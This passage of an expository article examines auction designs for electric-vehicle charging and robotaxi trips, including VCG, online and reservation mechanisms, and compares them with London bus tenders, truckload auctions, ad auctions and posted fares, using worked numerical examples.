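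The simulated station has five Nissan Leafs, which all arrive at 10 a.m. and could together draw 33 kilowatts. The station's limit is 15 kilowatts in the ordinary case and 10 in the crowded one. The prices come from New England's electricity market. The cost of delay comes from a Swiss survey in which drivers wanted an average of 31 dollars to leave an hour late.

On the winter day shown in detail, the station delayed nobody at 15 kilowatts. At 10 kilowatts the average delay was 24 minutes (0.4 hours), which costs a typical driver 0.4² × 31, or about 5 dollars. Selling power back to the grid was never worthwhile because the price of electricity varied by 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, while battery wear cost 13 cents. Even without wear, holding a car for an extra hour would have earned at most about 60 cents.

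The study simulated the crowded station 20 times using each driver's own cost of delay and 20 times using only the average. Knowing the individual figures cut total cost by 0.15 per cent, because nearly all the drivers surveyed gave figures between 30 and 34 dollars. The saving rose to 33.95 per cent when the study instead assumed that half the drivers did not mind waiting and the other half minded about twice as much as before. The case for the auction therefore depends on drivers differing more than this survey suggests. They may well do so at a station that serves both private cars and a fleet with idle vehicles, but the 33.95 per cent comes from invented data.

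The test also assumed that the station already knew when drivers wanted to leave and how much charge they needed. That information may be worth more than the cost of delay, but the test did not measure it.

### Who pays whom

In one constructed case, the station pays 104 dollars to a driver whose car arrives fully charged, and uses the car's battery to charge the others. A full Leaf battery holds 40 kilowatt-hours, worth less than 9 dollars at the highest price on the winter day, so most of the payment must be for delays or shortages that the other drivers avoid. The simulations set the cost of missing charge very high, at 10 dollars times the square of the shortage in kilowatt-hours, so a driver who leaves 3.2 kilowatt-hours short loses about 102 dollars.

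Because of payments like this, the mechanism does not guarantee a balanced budget. A driver who lends energy receives the full value of preventing the shortage, while the driver who gets the energy may pay only the cost of supplying it. As in a trip between one customer and one operator, each side receives the whole gain, and the station has to cover the difference.

In the simulations, drivers on average paid the station more than it paid them, and El Amrani and colleagues conclude that the station should not need a subsidy. That holds for a station where almost every car is a buyer. El Amrani and colleagues think batteries could plausibly become cheap enough for cars to sell power regularly. More drivers would then receive payments, and the station could on average pay out more than it collects.

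### What a 2.4 per cent error does to honesty

An exact search for the best schedule may have to consider every combination of departure times, which for five cars and 48 quarter-hours means 49⁵, or about 282 million. The paper uses a faster method that schedules each car separately and raises a penalty wherever the cars together exceed the limit. Its total cost is on average 2.4 per cent above the optimum.

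The proof that honesty is best therefore no longer applies. As with the greedy broker, a driver may gain from a false report that steers the method to a better schedule. But the driver can gain no more than the amount by which the schedule from honest reports exceeds the optimum, which averages 2.4 per cent of the total for all five cars. To find such a lie, the driver would also need to know the others' reports and the method's quirks.

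Errors in the bill may matter more. Each payment is the difference between two totals, one with the driver and one without, and the scheduling method may miss the optimum in both. If the totals are around 100 dollars, an error of 2.4 dollars is about a quarter of a 10-dollar bill, and an honest driver could pay too much. That error is 2.4 per cent of the total, 16 times the 0.15 per cent that the station saved by knowing drivers' real costs of delay. With drivers like those in the survey, a station would gain more from improving its scheduling method than from asking about delay.

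### Cars that arrive one at a time

Real cars plug in at different times, so the station has to decide who charges now without knowing who will arrive in an hour. It also cannot save unused electricity for later. The station therefore cannot use the VCG calculation, which compares complete schedules. Gerding, Robu and colleagues studied alternatives in *Online Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging* (2011).

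The simplest policy gives each hour of charging to the car present that values it most. Suppose the station can charge one car at a time. Car J is there for two hours and values its first hour of charging at 10 and a second at 4. Car K is there only for the first hour and would pay 5. Car L is there only for the second and would pay 2. The simple policy gives both hours to J.

No set of prices makes that policy truthful. J must pay at least 7 for two hours, 5 for beating K and 2 for beating L. At a lower price, some car that valued an hour less than K or L does would exaggerate and win. J can pay at most 2 for one hour, because a car that valued a single hour at slightly more than 2 would lose to K but beat L, and would not pay more than its value. J therefore gains at most 14 − 7 = 7 from two hours but at least 10 − 2 = 8 from one, so it does better by hiding its demand for the second hour.

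The paper's remedy, called burning, is to leave some electricity unused. The station uses the other cars' bids to set rising prices for J, here 2 for the first hour and 5 for the second. A second hour is worth only 4 to J, so J gets one hour and the other goes unused. L cannot have it, because L's price is the 4 that J would have paid. The two hours give the cars a total value of 10, compared with 14 under the simple policy and 15 if the station had known from the start to give K the first hour and J the second.

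The station can waste less by deciding later how much charge J keeps. It charges J's battery in both hours and, when J leaves, draws back any charge whose price is still above its value to J. If J and L both stay for a third hour and nobody else comes, J's price list falls to 0, 2 and 5. J keeps both hours for a total of 2, and L charges for free in the third. If the station had burned the second hour immediately, it would have had to give J the third, and L would have left with nothing. But drawing power back out of a battery quickly is not always practical.

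Reporting truthfully, about departure times as well as values, is then each driver's best strategy whatever the others do, but only under two conditions. The first is that drivers cannot claim to arrive earlier or leave later than they really do, which holds because the car must be plugged in. The second is that each extra hour of charge is worth no more than the one before. This suits the plug-in hybrids the mechanism was designed for, since a hybrid with a short charge can switch to petrol. It suits a driverless taxi less well if the taxi needs two hours of charge to finish its shift and can do little with one.

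Gerding and colleagues used data from a trial of 25 electric vehicles in Coventry and Birmingham to simulate the auction on streets of 30 and 200 houses, each served by a small transformer. The auction achieved at least 95 per cent of the value of an ideal schedule, or of a close approximation to one when there were more cars. The best fixed price did up to about 10 per cent worse on the small street and 5 per cent worse on the large one, even though the researchers set it with knowledge of the demand. When the station drew surplus charge back at departure, it usually discarded 1 or 2 per cent of the electricity. In the worst constructed cases, it would have to discard half.

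An online auction can make honest reporting each driver's best strategy without any forecast. However, it gives up the best schedule and sometimes wastes power, and drivers do not know their price until they unplug. Online versions of the VCG rule instead rely on a statistical model of future arrivals, and honest reporting is the best strategy only on average, given what everyone expects.

Robu, Gerding and colleagues (2013), in *An Online Mechanism for Multi-Unit Demand*, extended the burning auction and found that it could support 50 per cent more vehicles than random allocation of electricity at the same fuel cost. Robu, Stein and colleagues adapted the approach to cars with different maximum charging speeds. Rigas and colleagues used a simpler method, re-solving their full assignment problem as new cars arrived, which gave drivers on average 98 per cent of the best possible satisfaction.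 Later work such as *Near-optimal Online Algorithms for Joint Pricing and Scheduling in EV Charging Networks* (2023) sets prices and schedules together as cars arrive and aims to guarantee a share of what perfect foresight would achieve.

### Reserving today, swapping tomorrow

Drivers planning a trip want to know before they reach the station whether a port will be free. In *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations*, Su, Ju and colleagues (2025) let drivers reserve a session the day before and change it on the day, once they know when they will arrive. To make reservations worthwhile, the mechanism must leave a driver who reserved at least as well off as if they had simply used the reserved slot.

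Suppose one driver reserved the only slot for 2 and now values it at 7. A newcomer values it at 10, so the slot should change hands. If the station treats the slot as the first driver's property and runs a VCG auction on the day, the newcomer pays 7, the first driver's value for the slot, and the first driver receives 10, the newcomer's value. The station has collected 2 + 7 = 9 and paid out 10, so it loses 1.

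| Rule on the day | Who charges | Reserved driver gains | Newcomer gains | Station keeps | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG, reservation counts as property | Newcomer | 8 | 3 | −1 | 10 |
| VCG with no reservations | Newcomer | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Posted price, reservation stands | Reserved driver | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

Su and colleagues prove that whenever two drivers' possible values for a slot overlap, no rule, VCG or otherwise, can at once respect reservations, always give the slot to the driver who values it most, make it best for drivers to report their values honestly, and avoid a loss. The proof treats the station as an intermediary between one seller and one buyer, then applies the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem.

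The paper also shows that a station cannot guarantee that it will respect reservations, move slots to their best use and never pay a driver more than that driver has paid in. This result does not depend on honesty. The limit on payments is meant to stop speculators from reserving slots to resell them. But the driver who reserved for 2 was sure of a gain of 5, so if that driver loses the slot, the station has to refund the 2 and pay another 5. (The paper prints 3 for the net payment, but its own definitions give 5.)

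The obvious retreat is to move drivers only when their new slot is itself worth at least the gain they were sure of. This fails too, because it rewards lies. Suppose a driver has reserved the first of three slots for 2, and so is sure of a gain of 5. One rival would pay 13 for the first slot and another would pay 10 for the second. The driver has one of two sets of values:

| The driver's values | First slot | Second slot | Third slot | Slot under the rule |
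|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 7 | 7 | 4.5 | Second |
| Case 2 | 7 | 9 | 5.5 | Third |

In case 1 the third slot is worth less than 5 to the driver, so the rule cannot use it and must turn away the rival who wants the second. In case 2 the rule can use the third slot and serve everyone. The driver will be honest in case 1 only if the second slot costs at most 2.5 more than the third, and in case 2 only if it costs at least 3.5 more.

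Su and colleagues therefore give up efficiency and propose posted prices on the day. Drivers choose in order of arrival. Each can keep a reservation at no further cost, or cancel it for a full refund and choose any session still free at its posted price. Drivers gain nothing by lying, since they only pick an option from a list, and the station never loses money. Su and colleagues also expect few drivers to be at the station at once, so an auction on the day would have few bidders.

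The drawback is missed trades. In the example, the newcomer who values the slot at 10 leaves without it. In another example, two drivers each hold a slot worth 2 to them and want the other's, which is worth 7 to them. Neither can move first because the slot each wants is still taken, so they end up with a total value of 4 instead of 14.

One proposal is to hold a VCG auction the day before, when the station can gather many bids, and use its payments as the posted prices. A driver could then switch to another available session for the amount already paid. If the reservations were close to the best plan and nobody's value changed much overnight, the result is also close to the best plan. The loss can grow by at most the value of reservations that turn out to be worth less than their price, because those drivers may cancel. A more elaborate version posts a separate price for each session, equal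 to the loss that giving it to this driver would cause the other drivers, calculated from the previous day's bids.

The proof that drivers bid honestly applies only to the day itself, and the refund makes honesty the day before doubtful. Suppose a driver will value a slot at either 10 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 6. With a full refund, the driver should be willing to reserve at any price below 10, since cancelling is free. This driver would outbid one who is certain to value the slot at 8, then leave it unused half the time. A cancellation fee would discourage this but would also weaken the reservation. The design has not yet been simulated, so it is unclear how often missed swaps or idle reservations would occur.

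### When stations or fleets are the sellers

Auctions in which competing stations or fleets sell, as Lam's operators do, are much less common. In *Two-Sided Online Markets for Electric Vehicle Charging*, Gerding, Stein and colleagues described their market as the first two-sided one to match drivers with stations through advance reservations. Stations report the least they would accept for each slot. Drivers arrive over time, and each immediately gets the slot with the largest gap between the driver's value and the station's reported cost.

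The driver pays the station's reported cost. The study tried several rules for paying the station, including a reverse Vickrey payment, which equals the highest cost the station could have reported and still won that driver. With this payment, the market can pay out more than it collects, as it can when a customer and an operator both bid under the VCG rule.

This payment makes stations honest about their costs only if they ignore drivers who have yet to arrive. The paper proves that no payment can make them honest in general when each driver gets the best slot on arrival. In its example, one station has two slots, each costing it 2. The first driver values the early slot at 6 and the late one at 5, and takes the early one. The second driver would pay 10 for the early slot but has no use for the late one, so leaves. If the station instead claims costs of 8 for the early slot and 3 for the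 late one, the first driver takes the late slot and the second takes the early one. Overstating its costs lets the station sell both slots and raises the value created, net of true costs, from 4 to 11.

This also happened in simulations with 15 stations around a city centre. When stations reported their true costs, early drivers with little to gain filled the slots, and the result fell far short of the best possible. When stations learned to raise their prices, they kept slots for drivers who valued them more, and the market reached at least 90 per cent of the best possible value. The reverse Vickrey payment ran a deficit of around 10 per cent of that value. Paying stations what they asked created no deficit and did almost as well, though prices were less likely to settle. Another rule, which made it best for stations to report their true costs in this setting, had low efficiency and a high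 deficit. The paper suggests that plain posted prices may be the best choice for such a market.

The stations in this study repeatedly adjusted their prices to the same fixed set of drivers, whereas a real station would have to guess demand. Still, the result suggests a problem for the VCG approach. When buyers arrive over time, sellers who charge more than their costs may allocate capacity better than sellers who price honestly, because high prices can keep capacity available for later buyers who value it more.

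Other designs with competing sellers mostly use different rules. *Come back when you are charged! Self-Organized Charging for Electric Vehicles* (2021) describes a sealed-bid Vickrey auction between one car and one station, and notes that it also works with several stations. In *A Price-Based Iterative Double Auction for Charger Sharing Markets* (2019), drivers and charger owners adjust their bids and asks over several rounds. In *Competitive Charging Station Pricing for Plug-in Electric Vehicles* (2015), two stations announce their prices in the morning and drivers choose between them during the day, without an auction.

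In the design closest to Lam's, from *Zero Carbon V2X Tariffs for Non-Domestic Customers* (Shamash and Fan, 2025), fleets charge their vehicles when demand is low and offer the spare energy to a local grid at peak hours. Each offer specifies a block of energy from one vehicle, a half-hour, a price per kilowatt-hour and a fine for not delivering. A fleet may offer the same block for several half-hours, but the platform accepts it at most once. The platform picks the offers that save the most compared with buying on the wholesale market and pays each fleet by the VCG rule.

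The wholesale price works like a reserve price because the platform can always buy on the wholesale market instead. No fleet is therefore indispensable the way a lone taxi operator can be.

Shamash and Fan prove that fleets do best by making honest offers and never expect to lose. They name several earlier VCG designs for trading vehicles' energy, but say that these don't account for fleets or for the way a sale in one half-hour rules out a sale in another. Choosing the best offers is NP-hard, and they solve it exactly, which keeps the proof of honesty valid. However, their method needs a table entry for every combination of remaining demand across the half-hours. They recommend no more than ten half-hours at once. With a demand of 20 units in each, ten half-hours give 21¹⁰ combinations, or about 17 trillion, so in practice the platform would have to use far fewer half-hours or much larger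 units.

A fleet that also carries passengers would find it harder to calculate its true cost of selling energy. Energy that a vehicle sells at six in the evening cannot power its rides at seven, so the cost includes the fares it would miss, which depend on auctions that have not yet taken place.

Charging auctions may be more practical when the bidders are driverless fleets. In *Bid2Charge*, Stein, Gerding and colleagues question the usual assumption that drivers can report their preferences accurately, since most are not experts. A fleet's software already calculates what an hour's delay to a vehicle would cost, so it could at least use that figure in a bid.

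## Are such auctions used, and what do transport platforms do instead?

At the end of 2026, Las Vegas looks much like the market Lam had in mind. Amazon's Zoox and Hyundai's Motional, which each have their own driverless fleet, both take passengers through the Uber app. Zoox joined on 16 November, according to *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (Technopolis News, 2026). Broderick (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, that Motional's cars now run without anyone at the wheel.

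Uber may match a rider who requests an UberX, or one of four other ride types, with a Zoox. Riders can't request a Zoox specifically, but they can improve their odds of getting one by turning on autonomous rides in the settings. Uber's system chooses the car, whereas an auction would choose it by comparing the fleets' bids.

Uber has more than 30 partners in autonomous vehicles, though that count includes makers of delivery robots and drones, and some partners have not started commercial service. Singh's *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* describes a plan in which developers compete over the car while Uber controls the passenger, booking, dispatch and payment. This would put Uber in roughly the position of Lam's broker.

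Waymo, one of the market leaders, is moving the other way. It operated in 14 cities by September (Holt, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*). In June it left Uber's app in Phoenix after a three-year pilot, a split that Popa (2026), in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix*, attributes to competing strategies. An operator with its own customers does not have to bid in another company's auction. Washenko (2026), in *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix*, adds that Uber may start to rely on its own robotaxis, which would make Uber a bidder as well as the broker.

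Lam and his successors tested their auctions only in simulations. Evidence on how such auctions work in practice has to come from neighbouring markets.

### Competing on distance

Where two fleets sell through separate apps, a rider can open both and take the closer car. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (Caragiannis, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of competition without prices or bids. Each of two firms has as many cars as there are riders. One firm assigns its cars to the riders, the other sees this and responds, and each rider takes the nearer car.

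Suppose two riders stand at kilometres 10 and 20 of a straight road. The first firm has cars at 19 and 30, and its rival has cars at 2 and 29. The first firm would minimise its own driving by sending the car at 19 to the rider at 10 and the car at 30 to the rider at 20. But the rival has a car one kilometre closer to each rider, so it wins both. If the first firm instead sends the car at 19 to the rider at 20, it wins that rider and the rival wins the other. The winning cars then drive 9 kilometres to their riders instead of 17, and a broker comparing all four cars would choose the same assignment. However, the firms are trying to win riders, not to reduce driving, so nothing ensures this result in general.

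Caragiannis and colleagues prove that even deciding whether the first firm can keep one rider is NP-complete. In their tests on real ride-hailing data, simple rules of thumb came close to the best plan and ran far faster.

### Bus routes in London

London has bought bus services by combinatorial auction since the mid-1980s. Private operators bid to run single routes or packages of routes, usually for five years. According to Transport for London's *London's Bus Contracting and Tendering Process*, the transport authority sets the routes, frequencies and fares and keeps the fare income. The operator draws up the timetable, which the authority must approve. Because each winning operator is paid its own bid, adjusted for reliability, this is a first-price auction rather than a VCG one.

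In *Auctioning Bus Routes*, Cantillon and Pesendorfer (2004) studied 179 bus route auctions held between 1995 and 2001. The discounts operators offered for packages of two to four routes averaged 5.7 per cent of the total, or 28.4 per cent off the smallest route. The authority had expected discounts because routes in one area can share spare buses and depots. But Cantillon and Pesendorfer estimated from the bids that running two routes together cost slightly more than running them separately.

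Their explanation is strategic. Suppose an operator can run each of two routes for 5 and faces a different rival on each. One rival will ask 7 and the other 15, but the operator does not know which is which. If it bids just under 15 on each route, it wins one and earns nearly 10. If it bids only for the pair, at just under 22, it wins both and earns nearly 12. (The chapter prints 23, but 7 and 15 add up to 22.) The package bid is far below the sum of the single bids, although the operator saves nothing by running the routes together. Under the VCG rule, it would bid its true costs of 5, 5 and 10 and receive 22, and the buyer would learn the package's true cost.

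Few operators submitted prices for every route and combination of routes. In two-route auctions, 18 per cent of active bidders submitted a price for each route and a discounted price for the pair. The share was 3 per cent in three-route auctions and zero in four-route auctions. Each route attracted 2.71 bidders on average.

The system is still in use. The blog clondoner92 (2026), which copies the authority's announcements, reports that one company has won a joint contract until 2033 for routes 407 and 645, previously operated by different companies. D3 Tenders records that a five-year contract for route 222, signed in June 2026, drew two bids.

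A bus operator has months to prepare its bid and 8 to 10 months after winning to order vehicles, while a fleet bidding for a trip has seconds. But the fleet knows exactly where its cars are, and a bus operator has to estimate its costs for years ahead.

### Truckloads

American companies that ship goods by truck have used combinatorial auctions since the early 1990s. Porter, Swanson and Torma (2002) describe the first, at the logistics arm of the retailer Sears, which saved 13 per cent in 1993. Caplice and Sheffi (2006), in *Combinatorial Auctions for Truckload Transportation*, estimate that over a hundred companies held several hundred such auctions between 1997 and 2003. In the auctions Caplice and Sheffi managed, the cheapest set of bids would have saved the shippers 13 per cent on average. The shippers gave up about half of that saving to get the carriers and service they preferred.

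Most of these auctions had a single round of sealed bids and paid winners what they asked. Caplice and Sheffi had never seen anyone use the VCG rule to buy transport. They think its complexity for bidders, bidders' reluctance to reveal their values and its poor financial results for the auctioneer would each be enough to put a shipper off.

Their account of how carriers price a load applies directly to robotaxis. The least a carrier should accept for a load from i to j is

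R = D + Pᵢ − Pⱼ,

where D is the direct cost of the drive and P is what a truck can expect to earn from its next load if it is standing in that place. Suppose a drive between the city centre and the airport costs 10, and a free car can expect to earn 6 in the centre but only 1 at the airport. The fleet should ask at least 10 + 6 − 1 = 15 to go out and 10 + 1 − 6 = 5 to come back. This is a practical answer to the airport problem that defeated the batch auction, since the fleet can price each trip by itself. It works only as well as the estimates of P.

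Package bids have been less useful in trucking than theory suggested, because the winner gets only the right to be called when there is a load. A carrier that wins a loop from A to B to C and back may reach B and find nothing to haul. Carriers may also refuse a fifth or more of the loads they are offered. Supply Chain Digest reports that Caplice, who wrote his doctorate on these auctions, now considers them impractical, though some shippers still try them. A ride broker would avoid the problem of missing loads because its customers are already waiting for rides.

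### Where the VCG rule does work

The VCG rule's big commercial success is in online advertising. In *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, Varian and Harris (2014) report that Facebook sells its ads by VCG auction. They also explain why Google, where they worked, took ten years to adopt something similar.

Suppose a page has two ad slots, which get 100 clicks and 60 clicks. Three advertisers value a click at 5, 3 and 1. Google's original auction charged each winner the next-highest bid for every click. If everyone bids their true value, the first advertiser pays 3 per click and gains (5 − 3) × 100 = 200. It would gain more by bidding 2, because it would drop to the second slot and pay only 1 per click, for a gain of (5 − 1) × 60 = 240.

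Under the VCG rule, the first advertiser pays for the harm it does to the others. The second advertiser loses 40 clicks worth 3 each and the third loses 60 clicks worth 1 each, so the first pays 120 + 60 = 180. It now gains 320 from bidding honestly, compared with 240 if it dropped to the second slot.

Google considered switching its ad auction to VCG in 2002 but decided against it. Its engineers were busy with the existing auction, VCG was harder to explain to advertisers, and advertisers used to bidding below their true value would have had to raise their bids. In late 2012 Google introduced a version close to VCG for ads that match the content of a page. By then it wanted to vary the size and layout of ads, which the old auction priced badly, and the same bids had to compete in other auctions where bidding one's true value was already the best strategy.

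An advertiser can set one value per click and leave it in place for millions of auctions, whereas a fleet's cost changes every time one of its cars moves. The direction of payment also differs. In an ad auction the bidders pay the platform, which may earn less under the VCG rule than it could have but can choose to accept that. In a ride auction the bidders are paid, and the customer who covers the excess over their cost has no reason to care that the bidding was honest.

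### Rothkopf's objections, and whether software answers them

*Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf, 2007) is the best-known case against VCG. Rothkopf knew of no one who had used the general process in real commerce, but Facebook has since used it in its auction. Varian and Harris consider most of the standard objections irrelevant to their own case. Some of the thirteen reasons also hardly apply to rides. Tight budgets, for instance, stop buyers from bidding their full value, but fleets are sellers. Others matter more, though Rothkopf allowed that computerised bidding agents might avoid some of them.

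**Revealing costs.** Rothkopf imagines a builder that bids its true cost of 100 million dollars and is paid the next bid, 150 million. Its unions, banks and subcontractors then know that it has 50 million to spare. A fleet would have to worry about the broker. Suppose North bids its cost of 7, South bids 10, and the broker later raises its fees to take half of the profit that the bids reveal. North keeps 1.50 of its profit of 3. If North had bid 9, it would still have been paid 10, but the broker would have seen a profit of only 1 and taken 0.50, leaving North with 2.50.

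Software makes this worse, because a fleet that bids honestly thousands of times a day reveals its entire cost structure. Encryption that hides losing and winning bids from the broker might help. Rothkopf mentions several such schemes for simple Vickrey auctions, though nobody had used any of them.

**Trusting the broker.** A broker can also invent a bid. If it tells North that the second-lowest bid was 7.50, it pays North 7.50 instead of 10 and can keep the difference. This does not work in an auction that pays winners their own bids. A fleet's software could compare its payments over many trips with the payments it expects, which should expose a greedy broker but not a careful one. A broker with cars of its own can instead enter a real bid of 7.50 after reading North's.

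**Bids that are sure to lose.** Losing bids set the price, but an operator that knows it will lose has no reason to bid. In Rothkopf's example, adapted here to a tender, North's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5 and South's anything from 0 to 10, with a price ceiling of 10. If South always bids, the average price is 5.42. If South stays out whenever its cost is above 5, when it would lose anyway, the average price rises to 6.67. Software does help here, since a program that can bid on every request at almost no expense has no reason to skip those it will lose. A broker could also make regular bidding a condition of membership.

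**Pricing the combinations.** A bidder for n different items has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to price. Caplice and Sheffi report that nearly half of the carriers that take part in truckload auctions receive at least one invitation a day, and that responding to each takes more than a week of someone's work. Pricing a single ride is much easier, because identical seats need only five prices and a computer can work them out. A batch of 20 trips would have over a million combinations, each needing its own route calculation, so fleets would have to choose what to bid on, as the bus companies do.

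*An Iterative Combinatorial Auction Design for Fractional Ownership of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bogyrbayeva, Takalloo and colleagues, 2020) describes an auction for customers who want to share the lease of a driverless car. Software chooses the packages and bids for them. Prices rise over several rounds, so bidders learn approximate prices before the final bids. Spectrum regulators use the same format. *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?* (Levin and Skrzypacz, 2014) shows that this format has many possible equilibria, including some in which bidders demand too much or too little, or bid to hurt a rival.

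An auction may have too few bidders to keep prices down. *(Potential) Number of Bidders and Winning Bids* (Amaral, Saussier and Yvrande-Billon, 2013) found that across 806 tenders in London, more bidders were associated with lower costs. Automation cannot add a third fleet to a city that has two. Human drivers could add competition, however, because the fare at which a driver would take a trip limits what the broker has to pay an autonomous fleet.

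**Later auctions.** Rothkopf borrows an example in which Alice needs a ton of sand by Wednesday and can bid in auctions on Monday and Tuesday. What Monday's sand is worth to her depends on how many people bid on Tuesday. Similarly, the cost of using a car for a trip, or of selling energy from its battery, depends on the fares it would miss. Software can forecast those fares, but the "true cost" in the proofs then becomes an estimate that depends on what rivals will do.

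VCG prices are hard to follow, and bidding programs don't help with that. Google worried about explaining the rule even to advertisers, who buy ads for a living. A ride customer could see the fare rise when a new operator arrives, and a receipt could show that a company was paid 10 for a trip it offered at 7. Rothkopf recalls a New Zealand spectrum sale in which a firm that had bid NZ$7,000,000 paid NZ$5,000. A broker can quote one final price and hide the calculation, but then the customer also has to trust the broker.

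### Posted fares, commissions and franchises

Suppose a customer would pay up to 13 for a trip that costs North 7 and South 10. This is what happens under four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Both have a car free | Only South has a car free |
|---|---|---|
| VCG auction with a ceiling of 12 | Customer pays 10, North receives 10 | Customer pays 12, South receives 12 |
| Posted fare of 9, all for the operator | Customer pays 9, North receives 9 | No trip |
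| Fare of 12, platform keeps 25 per cent | Customer pays 12, North receives 9 | No trip |
| South has an exclusive contract, city sets a fare of 9 | Customer pays 9, South drives | Customer pays 9, South drives |

A posted fare, like a posted price for charging, gives nobody a reason to misreport, and the customer knows the price at once. But the platform has to guess the right fare. Suppose a trip is worth 1 and two operators each have a cost equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The auction always selects the cheaper operator and creates welfare of 0.67 on average. The best posted fare, two thirds, creates 0.59, or 89 per cent as much, if the platform picks at random between operators that accept. With five operators the percentage is about the same.

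In practice the platform would not pick at random, because it can see which car is closer. Caplice and Sheffi cite studies in which distance alone explains 80 per cent of the variation in truckload prices, and broad regional differences explain another 5 per cent. That suggests a rate card can come close to the right price for a journey, but it cannot reflect private information, such as a booking that a car already has at the other end. The gain from an auction comes mostly from using that information, and for short city trips it may well be too small to justify running one.

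With a commission, the operator receives less than the customer pays. If the commission is 25 per cent on a fare of 12, no operator with a cost above 9 will drive, even though the fare would cover a cost of 10 or 11. A flat fee for each booking would have the same effect. An auction does not remove this gap if the broker takes a cut to cover its own costs, as it presumably would.

Instead of auctioning single trips, a city can have fleets bid to serve a whole area, much as companies bid to run London's bus routes. Bidding then happens only once every few years, so newcomers have time to buy vehicles, and the only operator available at three in the morning cannot charge whatever it likes. The contract can also reward qualities that single-trip bids leave out. London pays up to 15 per cent extra for reliable service and deducts up to 10 per cent for poor service.

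The drawback is rigidity. In the table, South drives even when North could do it for 3 less. Marra and Oswald describe the same waste in London, where the winning company's garage is not always the closest one and buses run extra "dead miles" empty to reach the start of their route. A driverless fleet with exclusive use of a large zone would avoid much of this, because its control centre can send its nearest car. The remaining waste would occur mainly near zone borders, where the nearest car often belongs to the neighbouring company, and a city could auction only those trips.
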